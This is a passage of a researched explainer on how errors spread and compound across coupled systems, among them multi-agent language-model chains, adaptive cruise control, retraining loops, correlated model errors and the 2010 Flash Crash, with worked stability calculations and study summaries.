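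Telling the model to give priority to the evidence did not reduce the problem, and letting it answer before it saw the message did not prevent it. More accurate upstream models made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them. Removing all messages is not a solution, because when the upstream answer was right, removing the message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

Agents can also form networks in which an error reaches the final answer by several paths. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, estimate each agent's gain, here meaning how strongly a change in its input alters its output. They multiply the gains along each path and add the results. The total can exceed 1, meaning the error grows, even if every agent shrinks it. For example, four paths that each reduce an error to 0.3 of its original size give a total of 1.2. In tests with three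 base models, this method predicted which arrangements would respond most strongly to an error, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses. A direct statistical fit that ignored the paths reached 0.47.

The same team inserted factual errors into six arrangements of agents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 when all of them did. The other agents often compensated when only one had the error, but the group could do little to correct an error they all had.

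Some chains reduce errors overall. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of three models, in which each model saw the question and all earlier answers. An automated score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, a gain (last score divided by first) of 0.64. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the rewriting may have removed some correct content.

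Automated scores can mislead, however. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a scoring model that treated an agent's report of another agent's error as a hallucination. If one agent books the wrong destination and another points this out, such a model counts two errors, so catching the mistake makes the chain look worse.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents with a single agent given the same computing budget on six sets of tasks. In financial analysis, using a team with a coordinator cut the error rate from 65% to 37%. In a planning task based on Minecraft, using agents that worked separately raised the error rate from 43% to 83%. Those agents exchanged no messages, so they could not have caused the increase by passing errors to one another. Kim and colleagues attribute it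 to dividing up a task whose steps depend on one another.

The paper also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 among independent agents. Despite its name, this figure measures extra work in the records of the runs. The independent agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

When a team of agents fails, it often had the information it needed to avoid the failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate the records of 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Because the study covers only failed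 runs, it cannot show how often agents catch errors in time.

The records also contain a parallel to Cloudflare's zero scores. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of these runs, the collection's labels attributed the failure to an agent other than the coordinator, usually the one that browsed the web.

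How far an error travels also depends on how soon the work can be checked. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes software engineering as an exception among the tasks given to agents, because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. A long-term plan can't be tested this way, and an early error can compound through every later step.

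## When several loops act on the same surroundings

Control loops that act on the same surroundings can keep each other from settling, just as two showers that share hot water can keep disturbing each other's temperature. Engineers usually design and test each loop separately, so every loop may pass its test even though the combination is unstable.

### Two stable loops, one unstable pair

Two rooms share a supply of cool air, and each has its own temperature controller. When room A is 1 degree too warm, its controller takes more cool air and halves the error by the next step. Room B then gets less air and becomes *c* degrees warmer. Room B's controller works the same way, so the errors follow two rules:

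- A's next error = 0.5 × A's error + *c* × B's error
- B's next error = 0.5 × B's error + *c* × A's error

| Coupling (*c*) | Error in room A after 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 1.30 | 3.36 | 8.72 |

*Room A starts 1 degree too warm and room B starts at its target.*

At *c* = 0.6, both rooms keep getting warmer, although either controller alone would quickly remove any error. In a real building, the warming would stop by the time the air vents were fully open, if not sooner.

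Control theory has a simple test for such pairs, the small-gain condition. If each loop is stable by itself, the pair is stable as long as the product of the two gains stays below 1:

g(A) · g(B) < 1

Here g(A) is the largest possible ratio of the size of a disturbance in room A to the size of the disturbance in room B that causes it. If B stays 1 degree too warm, A loses half its error and gains *c* degrees at each step, so its error settles at 2*c* degrees. Each room's gain is therefore 0.8 at *c* = 0.4 and 1.2 at *c* = 0.6, and the products of the two rooms' gains are 0.64 and 1.44.

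The condition works because a disturbance that travels from A to B and back returns at no more than g(A) · g(B) times its original size. If the product is 0.64, the original disturbance and all its returns total at most 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, times the original. If the product is 1.44, each return can be larger than the last.

A pair that fails the condition may still be stable. Suppose the ducts were arranged so that a warm room B cooled room A instead of warming it. At *c* = 0.6 the product would still be 1.44, but the disturbance would return with the opposite sign and partly cancel itself. Both errors would fall below a tenth of a degree within ten steps. Engineers whose system fails the condition need a more detailed analysis before they can call it stable or unstable.

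### A gain that holds only inside the training data

To apply the small-gain condition, engineers need an upper limit on each gain that holds in every situation the loops can reach. They can often calculate this limit for a hand-written rule. They can measure a learned controller's gain in the situations they test, but the controller may react far more strongly in situations unlike its training data.

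Suppose room A has a gain of 0.8, so room B's gain must stay below 1.25 for disturbances to shrink. B's learned controller was trained on errors of up to 2 degrees, and B's gain is 0.9 in that range but 1.5 beyond it. A disturbance of 1 degree shrinks to 0.72 of its size on each round trip. A disturbance of 3 degrees grows by a factor of 1.2, which takes the rooms further from the training data, much as a single controller's mistakes can. The pair would appear stable in all tests with small disturbances.

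As in chains of models, an update that improves one part can make the whole system worse. A supplier who retrains room B's controller and raises its gain from 0.9 to 1.3 can make the pair unstable, even if the new controller does better in a test of room B alone.

### How a disturbance grows along a line of cars

The two rooms affect each other, but a car in a lane of traffic mostly affects the cars behind it. Each car reacts to the car ahead, which does not react in return, so a disturbance never comes back to the car where it started. Even if every car settles down after the disturbance passes, the disturbance can still grow from one car to the next.

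A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance to the first car shrinks on its way to the last. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) give a test for this. The gain, which is the size of a car's speed fluctuation divided by the size of the fluctuation in the car ahead, must not exceed 1 at any frequency.

To apply such a test, researchers need a model of how a car follows another. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use this equation:

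acceleration(t) = k₁ · [s(t − τ) − η − h · v(t)] + k₂ · [u(t − τ) − v(t)]

The car's speed is *v*, the speed of the car ahead is *u*, and the gap between them is *s*. The desired gap is η + *hv*, where η is the gap at a standstill and *h* is a time gap in seconds. The first bracket is how much the gap exceeds the desired gap, and the second is how much faster the car ahead is moving. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to each. The measurements of the gap and of the other car's speed arrive τ seconds late.

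For one production car at its shortest following setting, the team fitted k₁ = 0.052 per second squared, k₂ = 0.338 per second, *h* = 0.82 seconds, τ = 0.95 seconds and η = 8 metres. With these values, the equation gives the following gains.

| Time for one slowdown and recovery | Gain per car | Size after seven cars (first car = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 20 seconds | 1.03 | 1.2 |
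| 35 seconds | 1.28 | 5.6 |
| 60 seconds | 1.17 | 3.1 |

Quick fluctuations die out because the car is slow to respond to them. Slower ones grow, so the line is string unstable. Delay causes much of this growth. With τ = 0, the highest gain would be about 1.13 instead of 1.28.

A longer time gap would make this car string stable, but the gap would have to be about 2.5 seconds even without any delay, and longer with the car's actual delay. Longer gaps also reduce road capacity. A lane of five-metre cars at 30 metres per second carries about 2,900 cars an hour with gaps of 0.82 seconds, but only about 1,200 with gaps of 2.5 seconds. Manufacturers who want string stability without this loss of capacity need a faster or better-designed controller.

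### Tests of production cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two makes. They drove more than 1,200 miles, with each test car using adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car, and fitted the equation to each model at its shortest and longest following settings. All seven were string unstable at both settings.

The team checked this with a line of real cars. Seven cars of the same model, at the shortest setting, followed a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower slowed more than the car ahead of it. The last one slowed by about 25 mph and fell below the minimum speed of its cruise control, so the driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, a factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted equation had predicted that the last car would slow by only 21 mph, so it may underestimate the instability of the real cars.

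The controllers were conventional, so machine learning did not cause the instability. The study did not compare the cars with human drivers, who also produce stop-and-go waves, so it does not show whether the cars made traffic worse. Seven identical cars in a row at the same setting are rare on an ordinary road. The car models date from 2018, and manufacturers may have changed their controllers since.

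In a string-unstable line of cars, some disturbances grow but others can shrink. Gunter and colleagues had earlier found that a 2015 luxury electric car was also string unstable, but in simulations with their fitted model, lines of moderate length damped some disturbances. This fits the table above, where a ten-second fluctuation nearly disappears after seven cars. The same study cites road tests from 2003 and 2014 that also pointed to string instability, so the problem was known long before the 2018 models went on sale.

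### Controllers that damp traffic waves

An automated car can also have a gain below 1 and damp the waves that human drivers create. Stern, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), on a circular track with one automated car among about 20 driven by people. In one run, a strong wave formed while people controlled all the cars, and fuel consumption rose by 63.8%. The researchers then switched on a wave-damping controller in the automated car. Fuel consumption across all the cars fell by 27.9% and excessive braking by 74.4%.

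The review *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a ring-road experiment with larger effects, in which fuel use fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. The wave returned when the automated car went back to human driving, which is good evidence that the controller had suppressed it. However, a circular track exaggerates one car's influence, because nobody can overtake it and every wave comes back around to it.

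On a real road, a few cars that damp disturbances can be enough to stop a line of traffic from amplifying them, if the other cars amplify them only slightly. If 24 human drivers each make a disturbance 2% larger, together they increase it by 61%, since 1.02²⁴ is about 1.61. Adding one car with a gain of 0.6 reduces the total gain to 0.97, so the line as a whole no longer amplifies the disturbance. If each of the 24 cars had a gain of 1.23, as in the cruise-control test, their total gain would be about 144, and no realistic controller in one car could make up for it.

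Researchers tried this in open traffic in November 2022, on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They used 100 cars with custom cruise control, about 5% of the traffic, according to *CIRCLES*, the project's web page at Vanderbilt University. Many of these cars used controllers trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in simulation, to save fuel by damping traffic waves. The cars did not communicate with one another. A central server sent them target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old.

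### What the researchers measured and what they simulated

Vanderbilt University describes the result as smoother waves and lower fuel use for all vehicles, but gives no figures. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), which summarizes a Berkeley AI Research post, says the field tests "suggest" energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. The caution is reasonable because any such figure depends on an estimate of how the same traffic would have flowed without the controlled cars.

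Some of the benefit did not need machine learning. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a controller with hand-written rules during the same experiment. A monitoring system that tracked all vehicles on the road showed that a single car using this controller in one of four lanes reduced both speed oscillations and speed differences between vehicles. The field results therefore support wave damping in general more strongly than they support learned controllers.

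Most of the detailed figures come from simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) compared the candidate controllers before the experiment, using simulations in which 4% of cars were automated. The deployed system combined two learned controllers, one for low speeds and one for high speeds. The table compares this system with traffic in which people drive every car. The ranges reflect two versions of the software that set the target speeds.

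| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go waves | −17% to −23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Free flow | About 0% | About +1.5% | About 0% |

The benefit depends on the right controller being active. When Jang and colleagues ran the low-speed controller in free-flowing traffic, it saved fuel but cut the average speed by 28% to 34%. On a real road, a fault that activates the wrong controller could therefore make the cars obstruct traffic instead of smoothing it.

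The behaviour of the simulated drivers also affects the result. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) set their model of human drivers to be string unstable below 18 metres per second, so that waves would grow as they do on real roads. If real drivers amplify waves less than this model does, a damping controller would help less. With 4% of cars automated, their controller raised average miles per gallon by 20% on the recorded drive with the most waves. The gain fell to 15% when simulated drivers could change lanes, and throughput fell by 5%.

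This controller damps waves by leaving a larger gap, which lets it brake gently when the car ahead brakes hard. Two fixed rules limit the controller. If the estimated time to a collision drops to 6 seconds or less, the car brakes at its maximum strength regardless of the network's output. If the gap exceeds 120 metres or 6 seconds of driving, whichever is longer, the car accelerates. These rules keep an error in the network from causing a very short or very long gap, but they don't guarantee that the whole line is string stable.

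The project also considered a controller trained with DAgger to imitate an expert. The expert was a conventional controller with access to traffic data from further down the road. The developers chose it over human drivers because human driving causes the waves. In simulation, the expert saved 16.6% of energy on average and the imitator 14.5%, although the imitator could observe only its own car and the one ahead.

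### Coupling through retraining

The cars on Interstate 24 affected one another within seconds. Learned models can also affect one another over days or months, because engineers retrain them on data that earlier versions helped produce. A navigation app, for example, may forecast a long delay on a bridge, so drivers avoid the bridge and the delay never happens. Engineers then retrain the app on the short travel times that its forecast caused.

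Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this cycle, in which engineers deploy a model, people respond, and engineers retrain the model on the new data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about returns the same model. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- **ε is the sensitivity of the data.** It limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The paper measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other.
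- **γ is the strong convexity of the loss**, the penalty for errors that training minimises. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters. If γ is large, a small change in the data moves the best parameters only a little.
- **β is the smoothness of the loss.** It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small change in the data can have a large effect on training.

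The condition is the same as εβ/γ < 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio acts as the gain of the retraining loop.

Suppose the real travel time over the bridge is 42 minutes minus 0.4 times the forecast. If the app minimises squared error, γ equals β and the ratio is 0.4. A first forecast of 40 minutes leads to a real time of 26 minutes, which becomes the next forecast. The first five forecasts are 40, 26, 31.6, 29.4 and 30.3 minutes, and later ones approach 30, where the forecast matches the real travel time.

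Now suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so that the real time is 66 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 30 minutes would still be exactly right. But if the app starts at 31 minutes, its forecasts run 31, 28.8, 31.4, 28.3 and 32.1. The swings keep growing until drivers run out of ways to respond, even though every retraining fits the latest data perfectly.

Forecasting is especially difficult when a small change in the forecast can abruptly change the outcome. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is one half or more and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Something similar can happen when an institution acts on a cut-off, such as giving extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level.

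The paper also shows that for any ratio of 1 or more, there are cases in which retraining never converges. A particular system with a ratio above 1 may still settle, so a ratio below 1, like the small-gain condition, is sufficient but not necessary.

### Several models that retrain on shared data

Drivers usually have a choice of navigation apps, and the travel times that each app learns from depend on the forecasts of all of them. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the analysis to such cases. Let r be the ratio εβ/γ for one learner, where ε now measures how strongly its data react to changes in all the learners' models together. If each learner's loss depends on the other models only through the data, repeated retraining converges when

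r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ² < 1

If each learner has a ratio of 0.4, each adds 0.16 to the sum. Six learners meet the condition with a sum of 0.96, but a seventh raises the sum to 1.12 and breaks it, even though each learner's ratio is well below 1.

Six learners also settle much more slowly than one. A single learner with a ratio of 0.4 cuts its distance from the stable model by at least 60% each round. For six, the guaranteed cut is only about 2%, since the square root of 0.96 is about 0.98. Halving the distance can therefore take up to 34 rounds, or nearly three years if the companies retrain monthly. Conditions on the roads may well change before the models settle.

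A new learner strengthens the combined reaction only if it adds influence, rather than taking over some of the influence that others had. Suppose several apps forecast the time for the same bridge, and each extra minute in one app's forecast shortens the real time by 0.2 minutes. With four apps, the combined reaction is 0.8 minutes per minute of forecast, and the forecasts settle as the apps retrain. With six it is 1.2, and the forecasts swing more and more widely, as they did for the single app. But if the apps only divide the same drivers among themselves, each app's influence shrinks as their number grows, and the combined reaction stays the same.

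Showing that a market is unstable therefore requires measuring how strongly the shared data respond to all the models in it, not just counting the models. Narang and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic data and on a simulated market built partly from ride-share data, so their results do not establish how large the ratios are in practice. The same question applies to trading algorithms, which are coupled through the prices they help set.

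### Stability without a limit on coupling

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a result that does not depend on any of these conditions. It concerns no-regret learners, which update their models repeatedly and whose average loss over time becomes no higher than that of the best single model they could have chosen in hindsight. Ordinary gradient descent, which reduces the loss by moving the parameters in small steps, has this property for convex losses if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

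The paper's method keeps all the models that the learner produced and picks one at random for each use. This mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about. The proof holds however strongly or suddenly people respond. It also holds for any number of learners if each follows a no-regret method, so it covers the case of seven learners with a ratio of 0.4.

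Retraining on all past outcomes, instead of only the latest one, helps in the example that alternated between 0 and 1. Starting from 0, the learner's forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they approach one half. The swings shrink because each new outcome has less influence on the average as older data accumulate.

The guarantee may take a long time to become useful. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the paper's bound on the remaining instability is 1.5 · GD/√T after T updates, where G is the steepest slope of the loss and D is the width of the range of allowed parameters. If GD is 1, the bound falls to 0.05 after 900 updates. An app that updates after every trip could reach that number within minutes, while a company that updates its model once a month would need 75 years. For some types of loss, the bound falls much faster.

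The result also gives a weaker kind of stability than Perdomo and colleagues' condition, which guarantees that the model itself stops changing. A mixture is stable only on average over a whole run, so the individual models and the conditions around them may keep fluctuating. This may be acceptable for a recommendation service, but it is less reassuring for a power grid or a line of cars, where a single large swing can do damage even if the average is right.

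### Whether stable means accurate or safe

A stable model can be inaccurate. In the alternating example, the forecasts approach one half, but the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the forecast is wrong by about a half each time. No other fixed forecast does better, because the outcome moves away from whatever the learner predicts.

A model can also be stable and accurate while worsening the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges high interest to applicants it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 4% of a group would default at the normal rate, and each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to the actual default rate. If the bank starts with a forecast of 4%, repeated retraining raises it to 6.4%, then 7.8%, until it settles at 10%. The forecast is then accurate, but the bank's pricing causes six in ten defaults.

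A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after people have responded to it, and it usually differs from the stable model. The distance between the two is at most a constant times ε/γ, so they are close when the data react only weakly to the model but can be far apart when the reaction is strong. Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which the stable model has the highest possible loss.

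Even an optimal model is safe only if its loss function includes the harm in question. A loss that measures the error in forecast default rates doesn't count the harm to people who default because of the forecast. The learned controllers on Interstate 24 damped waves because their training rewarded low fuel use both in their own cars and in the cars behind them. Training a controller only for its own passengers' comfort would not have included this reward for keeping its gain below 1.

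## When many loops share the same error

An error can pass from one system to another through a chain of models, a line of cars or shared training data. In a common-cause error, systems fail together without passing anything on, because they use the same model, data or supplier, or face the same situation.

The Cloudflare outage involved both a shared error and a cascading failure. The proxies failed together because they all loaded the same faulty file, while the login service Access failed because it depended on the proxies. Removing that dependence would have protected Access, but the proxies would still have failed even if they had been separated from one another.

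Systems that share a flaw fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at once. If a car maker's cars all use a perception model that misreads a rare type of trailer, they may crash on different days in different cities, much like cars with unrelated faults. If a city's robotaxis all use a model that cannot handle dark traffic lights, a power cut could stop every one of them within minutes, and they would all request help at the same time.

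### Why a second monitor may add little

Suppose two monitors watch the same control loop, and each misses 1% of dangerous situations. If they fail independently, both miss 1% of 1%, or 1 situation in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses have a common cause that defeats both. The chance that both miss is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that one monitor misses and β is the share of misses with a common cause. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the chance that two monitors both miss is 0.00108, about eleven times as high as for independent monitors. The table extends the example to more monitors, assuming that the common cause makes all of them miss.

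| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A third monitor would barely help here, and adding more monitors cannot bring the rate at which all of them miss below 1 in 1,000. Halving the common-cause share β to 5% helps more, because two monitors would then both miss only about 1 situation in 1,700.

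Researchers often measure the overlap as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that two models are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If the errors of two models have a correlation of 0.1 and each model is wrong 30% of the time, both are wrong together 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The factor is 10.9 if each is wrong 1% of the time and about 101 at 0.1%. Joint errors become rarer as the models improve, but a safety calculation that assumes independence underestimates them by a larger factor.

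### Programs written independently by people

Long before machine learning, engineers relied on independence. Some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately, using the same specification, and every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they trusted.

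Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed in two of those. Based on the paper's figures, independent failures would have produced only about 126 tests with multiple failures.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the same case. Four programs shared a mistake in comparing angles, which made each of them fail between 71 and 206 times. But it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times, because different inputs can trigger the same mistake in different programs.

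Redundancy still helped a lot. By the published counts, the average program failed in about 700 of the million tests, while the average pair failed together in 13, compared with about 0.4 if failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the technique may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. In the experiment, students wrote short programs for a single problem, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. The results do show that conventional software, the baseline for many learned models, can also have common-cause errors.

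### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse in normal times, not just during a rare collective failure, even though it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking.

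Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A human evaluator ranks all three correctly 50% of the time and otherwise ranks them at random. The algorithm works the same way but is correct 70% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Other firm uses a person | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a person | 45.8% | 40.8% |
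| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45.0% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, slightly less than the 45.8% they would have if both used human evaluators. When the algorithm fails to rank the outstanding candidate first, the second firm works from the same ranking, whereas a second human evaluator would rank the candidates independently. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a human evaluator, which gives a 95% chance that one of them hires the outstanding candidate.

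Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm leads to this result, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. And the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

The theorem does not apply to every better algorithm. In the example, an algorithm that is correct more than 75% of the time would beat two people, and the loss at 70% is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

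### How often different language models make the same mistake

Buying models from different suppliers would avoid monoculture if those models made different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one collection of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

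Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. As models improve, separate failures could therefore become rarer while the share of failures that models have in common grows.

The comparison with random choice overstates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. The team also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to screen real CVs for the same job. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview. But some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, and good screeners should all reject unsuitable applicants.

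Because models share errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

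*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their forecasts is about as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Three models at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people at 0.2 to about 2.1. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

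Measuring the correlation between pairs of models may not show how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If the number of wrong models on each question is always zero or two, they never all fail together. If it is always one or three, they all fail on a quarter of the questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured shared errors among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No vote among these models could have solved those 17 problems. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure of all 67 models, so some of the 17 may not be real errors.

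Choosing a second model from another family makes the two models' errors less correlated, but they may still accept about as many of the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered as much as the correlation, so a less accurate second model from another family could cancel out the benefit.

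The same team found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Researchers give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But the test can't detect when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as a correct answer.

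Selecting models for their differences can help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how much structure the answers of 38 models share by measuring how well a program could compress them together. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This gain is useful but far smaller than independent errors would bring.

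Most of these studies used exam questions, and none measured failures in control loops. They are good evidence against assuming that models from different suppliers fail independently, but they can't show how often all the models in a fleet of cars or a power grid would fail at once.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets constantly provide shared triggers because traders everywhere react to the same prices. The best-known failure of automated trading happened on 6 May 2010, before modern machine learning. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed it in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

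Share prices were already falling that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

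This was a feedback loop whose gain depended on the other traders. If each contract the program sold led to *m* trades in total, including resales, those trades would cause it to sell 0.09*m* more contracts. The gain would reach 1 at about 11 trades per contract. The program treated high volume as a sign of many willing buyers, but much of the volume came from traders trading the same contracts back and forth.

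The E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, starting at 2:41 p.m. The exchange then halted trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

The fall had spread to individual shares as traders sold them to match the falling futures. Many firms' systems were programmed to pause after unusually large price movements, so they stopped trading at about the same time. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few moments earlier. By 3 p.m., most shares were trading at reasonable prices again.

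The crash therefore spread from one market to another while many programs also responded in the same way to the same price movement. None of the programs had to malfunction for this to happen. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied E-mini trades from that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. That pattern had caused no crash on the earlier days, but it did little to support prices against such heavy selling.

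How much the selling program contributed remains disputed. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and argued that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. The selling program followed a simple fixed rule, so the Flash Crash is evidence about fast, coupled automation, not about learned models.

### What financial authorities expect of shared models

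The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) described two ways shared models could cause trouble. If many lenders relied on the same flawed model component or data, they could all misjudge the same risks and misprice their loans. If trading firms used similar models, they could take similar positions and then all have to sell at once in a crisis. The Bank also warned that an outage at a widely used supplier could stop many firms from providing vital services. It cited the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted banking, payments and other services.

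The Bank also gave reasons why AI might reduce these risks. Better use of data could help firms avoid positions they would have to sell in a crisis, and more personalised investment products could make investors' holdings less alike. It also noted that collective mispricing of risk contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, long before banks had today's AI models.

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, published a report on monitoring AI in finance, with a case study on financial institutions' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers (FSB, 2025). According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, the FSB recommended watching for common data or pre-trained models that could make firms behave as a herd. The FSB acknowledged that market correlations and dependence on suppliers are particularly difficult to monitor,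 partly because data are limited. Regulators may therefore not know how many firms share a model until it fails.

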